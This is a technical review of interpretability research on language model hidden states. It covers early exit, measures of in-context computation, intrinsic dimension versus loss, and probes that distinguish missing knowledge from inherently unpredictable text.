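To estimate the most layers that early exiting could skip, Schuster and colleagues also used an oracle, a rule that is given the final layer's top token and exits at the first layer whose top token matches it. On news summaries, a T5 model with 8 decoder layers needed an average of only 1.53 layers per token, and the quality score barely changed (38.24, against 38.32 for the full model). However, they had trained this model to predict the next token from every layer, which, unlike ordinary training, encourages early layers to put predictions in a readable form.

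Without that special training, newer models can skip a much smaller share of their layers. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested several models with an oracle that exits once a layer's output is similar enough to the final layer's, allowing accuracy to fall by about 5 points. On MMLU, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B could skip the most layers, at 7.26%, followed by Llama 2 7B at 4.69%, Llama 3 8B at 0.18% and Qwen2-7B at zero. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Qwen2-7B still could not skip any layers, and the other three could skip fewer than on MMLU. Part of the difference from the T5 result comes from the stricter exit rule, because a middle layer can have the right top token while its other logits are still far from their final values.

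Wei and colleagues also show that the candidates and their probabilities can settle at different depths. In Qwen2-7B, the ten most likely tokens began to match the final ten while the logits as a whole still had low or even negative similarity to the final logits. In such a model, the lens would show the plausible tokens before it showed the model's final uncertainty. In GPT-OSS-20B, the logits were close to their final pattern throughout, and the changes were mainly in the ranking of close competitors. The similarity between middle and final hidden states also varied little from one input to another, so how late a state comes to resemble the final one is mostly a property of the model and only a weak sign of how hard the token is to predict.

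Two other papers from 2026 are more optimistic. According to *River-LLM* (2026), letting each token exit at its own best layer could make generation on GSM8K 3.3 times faster, with a 6% drop in accuracy. That figure assumes that deciding when to exit and recovering the skipped states for later tokens take no time. For *TIDE* (2026), a preprint from the company RightNow AI, Jaber and Jaber trained small classifiers on the hidden states of DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B. They report that all tokens exited early while the model read a prompt, but 95% of them exited at layer 31 of 32. In a demonstration on a single maths problem, 98 to 99% of tokens exited early during generation. Overall, throughput rose by 6.6%.

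Early exit has overhead of its own, so low speedups do not show that the information is missing. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) points out that checking whether the prediction has settled requires multiplying the hidden state by the whole unembedding matrix. And if a token skips the upper layers, later tokens have no states to attend to there, so the system must supply substitutes.

Early exit also tests only whether later layers would change the model's top token, which is narrower than testing how predictable the next token is. After "Vänern is", a model may settle early on "a" as its top token with a probability of only 20%. The oracle of Schuster and colleagues would exit there, even though the next token would still be hard to predict.

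### Hard to predict, little to compute

In a sequence of tokens drawn uniformly at random, the best possible prediction gives every token the same probability. The loss is high, but no amount of computation could lower it. High surprisal therefore does not imply that the prediction requires much computation.

Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, propose a separate measure of how much a model has to work out. They insert an extra layer in the middle of a model that compresses each hidden state into a noisy code z and rebuilds the state from it. The layers above receive only the rebuilt state. A small additional network predicts each code from the earlier ones. The "prediction of hidden states" loss, or PHi loss, measures how much the new code adds to that prediction:

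PHi loss at t = KL( q(z_t | h_t) ‖ p(z_t | z_1, …, z_{t−1}) )

Here q is the distribution of the code given the current hidden state, and p is the distribution predicted from earlier codes. Training minimizes the sum of the PHi loss and the ordinary next-token loss. Information that doesn't help predict later tokens raises the PHi loss without lowering the next-token loss, so training pushes it out of the code.

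A 12-layer transformer was trained on four kinds of sequence: memorized pieces, sequences from a small fixed set of artificial languages, sequences from a new artificial language each time, and random sequences. The random sequences had the highest next-token loss but a low PHi loss. Only the sequences from new languages, whose rules the model had to infer from the sequence itself, had a high PHi loss, although their next-token loss was intermediate. Across 1,000 new languages, PHi loss correlated with the length of the shortest description of the language's rules in a fixed code (partial correlation 0.37, controlling for next-token loss).

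The evidence is weaker in a pretrained model. Herrmann and colleagues added the PHi layer to Llama 3.2 3B and found a higher PHi loss on unfamiliar literature and code than on shuffled words, well-known software licences or multiplication tables. This pattern was clearest when they inserted the layer after layers 18 to 24, so they used those positions for the remaining tests. The layer disrupted the model's predictions when inserted near the bottom of the network. On step-by-step solutions to maths problems, the partial correlation between PHi loss and problem difficulty was only 0.079. PHi loss also rises when a random sequence is repeated, because the model has to carry the first copy forward to predict the second, even though copying is a simple task.

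*Multiple Token Divergence* (Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, avoids the extra layer. It measures the KL divergence between the model's output distribution and that of a small module, typically a single transformer block, which lacks the full model's newest hidden state. If the module predicts nearly as well, the model's full depth contributed little. With MiMo-7B, this divergence tended to be higher for harder maths problems (r = 0.179), even though the tokens in their solutions were easier to predict, with lower average surprisal (r = −0.249).

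Correct solutions tended to have a higher PHi loss than incorrect ones in Llama 3.2 3B, but a lower divergence in MiMo-7B. These opposite results could come from the models or from the measures, so neither PHi loss nor divergence can yet serve as a standard measure of effort.

### How far ahead a single state reaches

A hidden state may also carry information about tokens after the next one. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) transplanted single hidden states from GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model, into an unrelated prompt optimized to reveal what the state contained. With a state from the middle layers, the model's prediction for the token after next matched the original one in more than 48% of cases. A bigram baseline, which guesses from the preceding token alone, reached 20.1%. Linear probes on the same states did worse than the transplants.

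The share of matches rose with the model's confidence in the next token, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. A state from which the next token is easy to predict therefore often contains the start of a longer phrase, such as "New York City". The overall figure is inflated because Pal and colleagues used only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, and they supplied that token when reading out the one after it (for example, "New" when reading out "York").

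On general text, information about later tokens fades quickly. The probes in *Where's the Plan?*, trained on 1,000 passages, lost accuracy steadily with distance and fell to the unigram baseline at eight tokens ahead. The training set was small for probes with separate weights for every token in the vocabulary, so training on more passages might extend the range somewhat.

Text with a strong constraint is an exception. At the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, probes on large models predicted the second line's rhyme word far better, although it came about eight tokens later on average. To test whether the models use this information, *Where's the Plan?* replaces the state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of completions then switched to the new rhyme, with the largest effect at layer 33. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the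 replacement had almost no effect at any layer, and the models kept relying on the state at the first line's rhyme word.

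## Does the geometry of hidden states change with the loss?

Prompts with a higher average loss tend to have hidden states that spread out in more directions. The genre of a text and the amount of repetition in it also affect the spread, and they may account for much of the correlation.

### Intrinsic dimension

A hidden state with 4,096 entries is a point in 4,096-dimensional space, but the hidden states produced by real text occupy a region with far fewer dimensions. Similarly, a crumpled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but two numbers can specify any point on it. The intrinsic dimension of a cloud of points is the number of independent directions in which one can move from a typical point and stay in the cloud.

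Researchers usually estimate it from the distances between neighbours. In *d* dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r^d. If *d* is large, a slightly larger radius takes in many more points, so the second-nearest neighbour is barely further away than the nearest. For points that are spread evenly over a small region, with r₁ and r₂ as these two distances,

P(r₂/r₁ > t) = t^(−d)

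If r₁ and r₂ are the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, the median of r₂/r₁ is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a flat sheet and 1.07 in ten dimensions. In d dimensions, the natural logarithm of r₂/r₁ averages 1/d, so the estimated dimension is one divided by the average logarithm over all points. An average of 0.5 gives a dimension of 2, and an average of 0.1 gives 10.

This is the two-nearest-neighbours estimator. A generalization called GRIDE compares more distant neighbours, such as the second and the fourth. Both assume that density is roughly constant around each point. Viswanathan and colleagues checked this on six prompts in Llama 3 8B and found that density was roughly constant out to the 20th neighbour.

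Neighbourhood overlap measures how much a cloud's arrangement changes between two layers. It is the share of a token's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both layers, averaged over all tokens. If a token's four nearest neighbours are A, B, C and D at layer 10 and A, B, E and F at layer 11, its overlap is 1/2. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) uses a related measure, information imbalance, which is low when the neighbourhoods in one layer predict those in another.

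### Harder prompts have higher-dimensional clouds

The main evidence comes from a paper by Viswanathan and colleagues, first published as *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*. They studied Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT-6.7B on texts from the Pile, which draws on 22 sources, and cut every text to its first 1,024 tokens. The dimension of a prompt's cloud of hidden states is typically around 10 and tends to peak in the early to middle layers.

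To see how the cloud of hidden states depends on the order of the text, they cut prompts into 4, 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 blocks and shuffled the blocks. With more blocks, the dimension peaked higher and the overlap between adjacent layers around the peak was lower. Shuffling also made the states point in more similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity. This is compatible with a higher dimension, because adding the same large vector to every state raises their cosine similarity without changing the distances between them.

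In another experiment, they replaced between 10% and 100% of the words in Wikipedia texts with random words. The dimension was already higher with 10% of the words replaced, and it levelled off at about 40 to 60%. Across unaltered prompts, the logarithm of the dimension correlated positively with average surprisal in all four models, from the early layers onwards. This correlation is better evidence than the results from shuffled and corrupted texts, which differ from ordinary text in many ways besides being harder to predict.

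Earlier studies built the cloud differently. They took only the last hidden state of each text and compared whole collections of texts. Viswanathan and colleagues put the results side by side:

| Points in the cloud | Estimator | Spearman correlation of dimension and loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last states of many texts, OPT-6.7B | Expected simplex skewness | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Last states of many texts, OPT-6.7B | Two nearest neighbours | 0.13 | 0.5 |
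| Last states of many texts, several models | GRIDE, distant neighbours | −0.46 | 0.09 |
| All states of one prompt, OPT-6.7B | Two nearest neighbours | 0.69 | < 0.01 |
| All states of one prompt, OPT-6.7B | GRIDE, 4th and 8th neighbours | 0.73 | < 0.01 |

The correlations of 0.13 and −0.46 could be due to chance. But shuffling also has opposite effects on the two kinds of cloud, raising the dimension of a single prompt's cloud and lowering that of a cloud of last states. The meaning of a high dimension therefore depends on which hidden states make up the cloud.

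### Why dimension might follow entropy

Viswanathan and colleagues explain the last-layer correlation between dimension and surprisal in three steps, which they check in Llama. First, the unembedding is a linear map, so the logits should have about the same dimension as the final hidden states, and the two dimensions correlate at 0.98. Second, the dimension of the logits correlates with the prompt's average output entropy at 0.6. Third, average entropy is close to average surprisal over a long prompt.

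The second step is the weak one. To motivate it, they use a toy model in which every possible way of dividing the probability among n tokens is equally common. The cloud of predictions then has n − 1 dimensions, and the average entropy in nats is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

The entropy is 1.93 for 10 tokens and 2.60 for 20, so it grows roughly with the logarithm of the dimension. The paper gives no general proof for the logits of real models.

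No proof can link the intrinsic dimension of hidden states to the certainty of the model's predictions for every possible cloud of states. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies all the distances by ten, so the ratios between distances, and hence the dimension, stay the same, but nearly every prediction becomes close to certain. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) gives other counterexamples. One uses an unembedding with many similar token vectors on one side and a single token vector on the opposite side. A cloud of states pointing towards the crowded side spreads its probability over many tokens, while its mirror image puts nearly all of it on one. The distances within the two clouds are identical, so their dimensions are too. Pedashenko and colleagues accept that training may still produce a correlation in practice.

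The explanation has a further problem in the middle layers. If the dimension there reflected the uncertainty of the unfinished prediction, it should correlate positively with the tuned-lens entropy at the same layer. It does in the GPT-2 models from the early layers onwards, and in Pythia from the middle layers. In Llama, however, the correlation is about −0.5 around layer 20, even though the dimension there correlates positively with the final surprisal. Viswanathan and colleagues do not explain this.

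### The high-dimensional middle layers

The peak in dimension also appears in clouds of last states. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found it in five models on three datasets in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They argue that the states in this high-dimensional phase are the first to contain a full linguistic description of the text and the first to work well as input for other tasks. Models that reached the phase at an earlier layer predicted text better.

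Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, compared dimension with surprisal at each layer, using the tuned lens to measure surprisal. Their clouds contained the last states of 10,000 passages of 20 words. They also tested how well each layer predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories. In OPT-1.3B, layer 17 predicted it best, and surprisal began to fall sharply at that layer. Dimension and brain prediction had a correlation of 0.96 across the layers. Cheng and Antonello conclude that the network first builds a rich description of the text and then narrows it to a prediction. The change was more gradual in Pythia.

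*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026), a larger study of six language models, found that surprisal falls steadily from the first layer to the last, while dimension rises to a peak in the middle and then falls. Dimension generally grew at every layer as Pythia 6.9B was trained, even though training lowers the loss. So higher dimension goes with higher loss across prompts, but with lower loss across stages of training. These two comparisons also use different clouds of points, which may partly explain the opposite results.

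Cheng and colleagues also used dimension and surprisal together to predict how well each layer, including layers of speech models, matched the brain data. With fMRI, an increase of one standard deviation in dimension predicted a match 0.63 standard deviations better, while surprisal had an effect of about zero. With electrodes placed on the brain, the effects were 0.97 for dimension and 0.26 for surprisal. Dimension must therefore capture something about a layer beyond its surprisal.

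They don't think high dimension itself causes the match, because random features with even higher dimension predicted brain activity poorly. They see high dimension as a by-product of learning rich features. The same could be true for the loss, since none of these experiments directly changes the dimension of a cloud to see whether the model's predictions get worse.

### Splitting entropy into cumulants

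The spread of a prompt's predictions has an exact relationship with their entropy. Viswanathan and Park (2025), in *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion*, take the output distributions q₁ to q_N at the N positions of a prompt and their average q̄. Then

average of H(qᵢ) = H(q̄) − average of KL(qᵢ‖q̄)

The equation has the same form as the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, with positions in a prompt taking the place of parameter settings. If a prompt has two positions, and the model is certain that the next token is "the" at one and "of" at the other, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction diverges from that average by 1 bit, and the predictions' average entropy is 0.

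Viswanathan and Park then break the divergence down further. Draw a token from qᵢ, and subtract its logit at position i from its logit in the average prediction. This gap varies with the token drawn, and in nats

KL(qᵢ‖q̄) = κ₂/2! + κ₃/3! + κ₄/4! + …

The κ terms are the cumulants of the gap, which describe the shape of its distribution. κ₂ is the variance, κ₃ reflects asymmetry, and κ₄ reflects how often extreme values occur. If the gap follows a normal distribution, all the terms after the first are zero, so the divergence is half the variance.

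In GPT-2 Large, again with the tuned lens, the higher cumulants of an ordinary prompt rose through the middle layers and then levelled off, but they stayed near zero when the tokens were shuffled. The variance term was about the same in both cases, so the two differed in the finer shape of the distribution. For ordinary prompts, the gap between the entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy also grew with depth. In Pythia-160M, this gap grew during training.

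These results concern the geometry of predictions rather than of hidden states. Two sets of logits that give the same probabilities have the same cumulants, so the method cannot find anything in the final state that isn't also in the output distribution. The cumulants are related to average entropy by definition, but Viswanathan and Park leave their relationship to loss for future work. They found that mathematical prompts had lower variance terms than web text but higher sixth and seventh cumulants in the middle layers, so these measures depend on the type of text.

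### Length, genre and repetition

Pedashenko and colleagues challenge the correlation between dimension and loss. They analysed 172,750 texts, written by people and by language models, and estimated dimension from the length of the shortest network of lines that connects all the points. In *d* dimensions, this length grows as n^((d−1)/d) with the number of points n, so four times as many points double it in two dimensions and multiply it by about 3.5 in ten. With Gemma-2-2B, dimension correlated clearly with loss, but only weakly once they divided the loss by the length of the text. They conclude that dimension and loss are essentially unrelated after controlling for text length, except in texts with a very low dimension.

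Prompt length cannot explain Viswanathan and colleagues' result, because all their prompts had 1,024 tokens. The conflict could come from the models, the estimators or the texts. Pedashenko and colleagues included texts as short as 150 tokens, whereas Viswanathan and colleagues consider their estimates reliable from about 500 tokens. If the estimates for short texts were noisy, they would weaken a real correlation.

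Genre is a more serious problem for the positive result. In the texts that Pedashenko and colleagues studied, the average dimension was 7.5 to 8 for scientific writing, 8 to 9 for news and encyclopedia articles, and 9 to 10.5 for essays, opinion and fiction. If scientific prompts had dimensions near 8 and losses near 2 bits, and stories had dimensions near 10 and losses near 4 bits, dimension and loss would correlate strongly across all prompts even if they were unrelated within each genre. Both studies pool their genres when they correlate dimension with loss, so neither rules this out. Calculating the correlation separately for each of the Pile's 22 sources would be a simple test.

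Viswanathan and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones using the dimension at each layer of Llama. Its accuracy was 90 to 94% on three datasets, which shows how much the dimension depends on the type of text. In one dataset, the harmless texts came from the Pile and the malicious ones from elsewhere, so a difference in style may have been enough to tell them apart. On a dataset of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), dimension gave 92% accuracy and tuned-lens entropy 65%. Entropy did better on shorter prompts from the same dataset, with at least 88% accuracy, compared with at most 68% for dimension.

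Repetition could affect both dimension and loss. It tends to lower the loss because a model can predict a repeated phrase by copying it. Pedashenko and colleagues found that dimension rises with vocabulary variety and falls when sentences repeat each other's words. When they destroyed a text's meaning but preserved its pattern of repetition, the dimension changed little. This result weakens the evidence from random word replacement. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the effect of replacement to lost coherence, but random words also break up repetitions. Shuffling keeps the same tokens but breaks up repeated phrases too.

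Even a correlation that survived all these controls would hold only between prompts, not between the tokens within one. To compare tokens, researchers can estimate a local dimension from the neighbours of a single hidden state. Pedashenko and colleagues cite Ruppik and colleagues (2025) as finding that this dimension is lower around common tokens than around rare ones. A test of whether it tracks the loss would therefore have to control for token frequency, and probably for word class. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* separates word classes by estimating a dimension for each part of speech. The test would also have to control for output confidence, because doing so removes most of the relationship between the loss and simple statistics such as the length of a hidden state.

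## Can hidden states tell missing knowledge from text that is inherently unpredictable?

Linear probes are good at distinguishing epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge), as after "Vänern is the largest lake in", from aleatoric uncertainty (inherently unpredictable text), as after "Vänern is", when a much larger model supplies the labels. But they may not be detecting missing knowledge at all, because they could succeed just by recognizing where a text allows only one answer.

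Ahdritz and colleagues designed the experiment behind this finding. Earlier work on what models know had mostly used question answering, where each question has one known answer and nearly all uncertainty is epistemic. Ordinary text mixes epistemic uncertainty with inherent unpredictability and has no labels to tell them apart.

### A larger model as the answer key

Ahdritz and colleagues use a large model as a stand-in for the truth, because larger models predict text better and so should have less epistemic uncertainty. In their main comparison, they run LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B on the same text. Where the small model is unsure and the large one is confident, the token was predictable, so they label the small model's uncertainty epistemic. Where both are unsure, they label it "aleatoric-like". This method fails if the large model has memorized the text, because it would then be confident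 about tokens that nobody could have predicted. They therefore use 71,586 Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended.

The two models' entropies are correlated, so a probe could predict the large model's entropy well using only the small model's. To prevent this, Ahdritz and colleagues train separate probes for narrow bands of the small model's entropy, such as 2 to 3 bits. Within a band, the small model is about equally uncertain at every token, so its entropy is almost no help in predicting the large model's.

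They also leave a gap between the classes. If the small model's entropy is 2.4 bits, a token counts as epistemic when the large model's entropy is below 0.2 bits, and as aleatoric-like when it is between 2.3 and 2.5 bits. If the large model's entropy is 1.2 bits, they discard the token. They then balance the classes for each preceding token. If "in" comes before 300 epistemic and 100 aleatoric-like examples, they discard about 200 of the epistemic ones at random.

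### How well the probes do

On the test articles, a linear probe on the middle layer of LLaMA 7B predicted with an AUROC of 0.93 whether LLaMA 65B would be confident, where guessing gives 0.5. The best threshold on LLaMA 7B's own entropy reached 0.54, as did a probe on the initial embedding, which contains only the preceding token. As a stricter baseline, Ahdritz and colleagues applied the threshold after fine-tuning LLaMA 7B's final layer on LLaMA 65B's predictions, which gave it some training on this kind of text. This reached 0.66.

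The probes also worked on other kinds of text without further training. All the probes in this table are linear, read a middle layer and learned only from Wikipedia:

| Small and large model | Entropy threshold, Wikipedia | Threshold after fine-tuning, Wikipedia | Probe, Wikipedia | Probe, code | Probe, European Parliament | Probe, Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
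| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

With LLaMA 65B as the large model, a linear probe on the last layer of LLaMA 7B scored only 0.88 on Wikipedia, but a small neural network on the same layer scored 0.92. The last layer therefore still contains most of the information, but in a form that is harder for a linear probe to extract.

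These scores come from favourable conditions. Without the gap, and with the classes split at 1 bit, the linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.83 and its accuracy fell from 85% to 75%. Accuracy near that boundary was no better than chance. Balanced classes help too, because in ordinary text the large model is rarely confident where the small one is not. Ahdritz and colleagues also trained probes to predict the large model's entropy on unbalanced text. When they used a nonlinear probe to flag tokens where that entropy was below 1 bit, 70% of the flags were correct, but the probe found only 14% of such tokens, and a linear probe found 2%.

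### One right answer, or missing knowledge?

Because the small model's uncertainty barely varies within an entropy band, the probe only has to detect whether the text allows one answer or many. A hidden state that indicates "the name of a country comes next" would be enough to classify the uncertainty after "Vänern is the largest lake in" as epistemic, whatever the model knows about Sweden. A probe for missing knowledge would also have to separate the facts a model has from those it lacks, and the bands exclude most of the facts it has. Ahdritz and colleagues accordingly write that models "know what is knowable".

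Even this narrower ability could depend on shallow cues. The epistemic tokens tend to belong to dates, people's names and technical vocabulary. Balancing by the preceding token removes the cues in that token, but a probe could still use a cue from a few words back, such as an opening bracket after a person's name.

Two results suggest that such cues matter. In Pythia 1.4B, the hidden states after layer 1 already held enough information for the task, although one layer gives a model little opportunity to look up facts. On Wikipedia, a last-layer probe scored 0.91 for an early version of the same model (step 9,000 of 143,000) and 0.86 for the finished model. The early version may have been unsure about more obvious facts, which would make the test easier. On code, however, the probe scored only 0.57 for the early version, against 0.75 for the finished model. A high score on Wikipedia is therefore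 weak evidence by itself, and the transfer to code and parliamentary debates is better evidence that the probe detects something general.

The small model's candidate tokens might also show whether it lacks knowledge or the text is inherently unpredictable. If it splits its probability between "Sweden", "Norway" and "Finland", only one can be right, whereas "a", "the" and "located" could all be natural. Entropy ignores which tokens the candidates are, so the right comparison would be a classifier that takes the full output distribution as input, and the baselines do not include one.

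### Errors in the answer key

The large model also has gaps in its knowledge, so the aleatoric-like class includes facts that neither model has learned, as well as open-ended text and mixtures of the two. One example from Ahdritz and colleagues breaks off partway through Anastas Ngjela's date of death. The date is a fact, but the example counts as aleatoric-like because LLaMA 30B's next-token prediction was uncertain.

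Comparing entropies also misses some disagreements between the models. Suppose the small model divides its probability equally among four names and the large model does the same with four different names. Both have an entropy of 2 bits, so the token counts as aleatoric-like, even though the small model is badly wrong if the large model is right.

Probes do not seem to depend on which large model supplied their training labels. A last-layer linear probe trained on labels from LLaMA 30B scored 0.87 on labels from LLaMA 65B, compared with 0.88 for a probe trained on the 65B labels. But the two large models share their training data and probably many of their gaps in knowledge. Ahdritz and colleagues tried to make labels without a large model by using the knowledge base Wikidata to write pairs of prompts, one with a single right answer ("Stockholm is located in") and one with many ("Sweden is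 home to"). They could not write varied enough prompts, and the models did not respond to them as expected, so the large models' labels still have not been checked independently.

### Does the model copy a hint?

Ahdritz and colleagues also devised a test that needs no probe, the In-Context Learning Test. It uses the large model only to score the results. The idea is that a model that lacks a fact should accept it from the context, while a model facing an open-ended continuation should not be swayed by one example. The test has four steps:

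1. Give the small model a prompt, such as "Vänern is the largest lake in", and list its most likely next tokens.
2. For each candidate, write the prompt followed by the candidate, then a marker that separates documents, then the prompt again.
3. Run the small model on this longer text and compute the entropy of its new prediction.
4. Take the lowest entropy over all the candidates. A low value suggests that the uncertainty was epistemic.

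The marker makes the hint look like a separate document. Every document should agree that Vänern is in Sweden, but where one continues "Vänern is" with "a", another may well continue differently.

A toy experiment showed that a transformer can learn to copy selectively. Ahdritz and colleagues trained a model of about 100 million parameters on questions made of bits, each with a one-bit answer. The first bit of a question marked its type. Epistemic questions each had a fixed, randomly chosen answer, while aleatoric questions got a new random answer each time. During training, the prompt sometimes contained a hint, which was an earlier copy of the question with its answer, so copying helped only on epistemic questions. In the examples they show, the trained model gave both answers about equal probability without a hint. After a hint, it adopted the suggested answer to an epistemic question,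 even when the hint was wrong, and ignored the hint for an aleatoric one. Real text has no bit that marks the type of uncertainty, so this shows only that the behaviour is possible.

On real text, the test worked moderately well for LLaMA. When the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, the AUROC was 0.71 for the 7B model with labels from the 30B model, 0.68 for 7B with labels from 65B, and 0.61 for 30B with labels from 65B. An entropy threshold scored 0.55 or 0.56. Some of the test's apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. In the Ngjela example, the label was aleatoric but the test did not classify the uncertainty that way, which seems right for a date of death.

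The test failed on Pythia. Three Pythia models of different sizes scored 0.53 or 0.54, no better than an entropy threshold, because Pythia tends to repeat whatever is in its context. Ahdritz and colleagues did not find out why it does this, but they suspect the document markers. LLaMA marks both the beginning and end of a document, whereas Pythia marks only the end. On LLaMA, leaving out the marker reduced the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56.

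### What copying shows about use

The copying test measures behaviour, so it comes closer than a probe to showing that a model uses the distinction. LLaMA responds differently to repeated context in the two classes, but it may do so using information other than what the probe reads. Ahdritz and colleagues did not intervene on hidden states. Researchers could test whether LLaMA uses the probe's information by ablating the probe's direction and checking whether LLaMA starts to copy as indiscriminately as Pythia.

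On the Pile, a linear probe on Pythia 1.4B reached 0.92, while the copying test reached 0.54. The model's hidden states therefore contained information that distinguishes missing knowledge from inherent unpredictability, but this information did not noticeably affect copying.

The LLaMA result also has more than one possible explanation. When the hints were random tokens instead of likely candidates, the AUROC was still 0.61, so more than half of the test's advantage over guessing remained. LLaMA may follow even random hints when it lacks a fact, as the toy model followed wrong ones, or repeating the prompt may lower the entropy regardless of the hint. The score cannot distinguish these explanations because it measures how concentrated the new prediction is, not which token is most likely.

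Models also sometimes follow a hint that contradicts what they know. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question without context, with correct context and with incorrect context. It found that misleading context could turn correct answers into wrong ones while the model's uncertainty stayed low. Accepting a hint therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. The entropy bands partly reduce this problem, because they limit the copying test to tokens the model was already unsure about.

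### Work since 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated the probe experiment on newer pairs of models. Several later papers take up parts of it, and some address its weaknesses.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) also uses a stronger reference model, but it doesn't compare entropies. It measures the loss that smaller models could avoid if the reference were right. This is a KL divergence, so it can detect when two models have the same entropy but put their probability on different names. For one model family, the paper leaves out the largest available size because the reference becomes less reliable as the smaller models approach its quality. However, the paper studies ensembles of models, not what a probe can read from one model's hidden states.

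Ensembles also supply a measure of epistemic uncertainty that needs no larger model. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, estimate it for each token from several small "draft" models with output distributions q₁ to q_K and average q̄. If p is the averaged prediction of many plausible versions of the target model, then

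average of KL(q_k‖p) = average of KL(q_k‖q̄) + KL(q̄‖p)

The first term on the right measures how much the drafts disagree with each other, and the second measures their joint distance from the target. On grade-school maths problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target, this method reduced the estimation error by up to 37% compared with other methods. Park and colleagues measured the error against versions of the target that they made by adding noise to its parameters. If all these versions lack a fact and make the same guess, they agree, so the measure shows no epistemic uncertainty, even though comparing them with a larger model that knew the fact would reveal the gap.

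The router in *R2R* (2025), a practical system, is closer to the original probe. It predicts at each token whether a small model is departing from a large model's line of reasoning. Its inputs are the small model's last hidden state, the 100 highest logits and the embedding of the predicted token, so its success doesn't show what information the hidden state adds beyond the model's output.

*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) uses separate linear probes for knowledge and type of answer. The first predicts from the hidden state at the end of a name whether the model has encountered that person or thing. This probe worked best just before the middle layer. The second predicts whether the coming completion will be a specific name or a general category. Combining two such probes on ordinary text would show whether hidden states indicate missing knowledge as well as the presence of a single right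 answer.

Some evidence also suggests that ambiguity and ignorance need different probes. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tests ways to improve probes that predict whether a model's answer is right. Training on artificially induced epistemic uncertainty, created for example by making a model unlearn facts, improved on the basic probe in 11 of 12 settings. Training on 1,000 questions labeled for ambiguity helped in only 8, and often made the ranking of right and wrong answers much worse. These results concern whole answers, so they may not carry over to single tokens.

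In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) go furthest in separating kinds of uncertainty token by token. They look for four directions in the hidden states of Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral: ambiguity, incompleteness (missing information or knowledge), conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each category, they take words that express doubt and words that express certainty, and estimate which direction in a middle-to-late layer makes the model more likely to produce each word later. They subtract the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction to get the category's direction, then make the four directions perpendicular. The method needs no labels or training.

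A score that combines these directions with output entropy predicted wrong answers slightly better than entropy alone. Among answers of similar length, adding the directions raised the AUROC from 0.661 to 0.684 for Gemma, from 0.689 to 0.710 for Qwen and from 0.626 to 0.683 for Magistral. But the score pools the four categories, so these results don't show whether the model distinguishes between them.

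Braun and colleagues also steered the models along each direction, which could make them hesitate even on simple questions. This is evidence that the directions affect behaviour, which the probe experiment lacks. However, because the directions come from words about doubt, they may track what a text says about uncertainty instead of what the model knows. When Qwen3.5 correctly answered that Shakespeare never specifies whether Hamlet was left-handed, the method read incompleteness at "specifies", although the information is missing from the play itself. Comparing the readings with a stronger model's confidence, as Ahdritz and colleagues did with their probes, would show how often "incompleteness" coincides with a gap in the model's own knowledge.

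## Do hidden states reveal errors that the output probabilities miss?

Hidden states seem to contain some information about upcoming errors that output confidence misses, but much less than raw probe scores suggest. When a probe predicts a token's loss, more than half of its success usually reflects the model's output confidence. Carmichael's single-author preprint on 26 models is the most extensive attempt to measure the rest. Carmichael also claims that a model's architecture determines whether anything is left beyond output confidence, but the evidence for that is weaker.

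### Taking confidence out of the target

Carmichael first fits a regression that predicts each token's loss from the output confidence and the length of the hidden-state vector. A token gets the label 1 if its loss is higher than the regression predicts and 0 otherwise. The label marks tokens that were harder to predict than expected from the model's confidence, which may be quite different from the hardest tokens overall.

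If we ignore the vector's length and assume that the regression predicts a loss of 5 − 5 × confidence, in nats, the predicted loss at a confidence of 0.6 is 2 nats. The slope was close to −5 in the four models for which Carmichael reports it. If the most probable token comes next, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.5 nats, and the label is 0. If a token with a probability of 0.03 comes next instead, the loss is about 3.5 nats and the label is 1. Among tokens with the same confidence, the label mostly separates the cases where the most probable token came next from those where an improbable one did.

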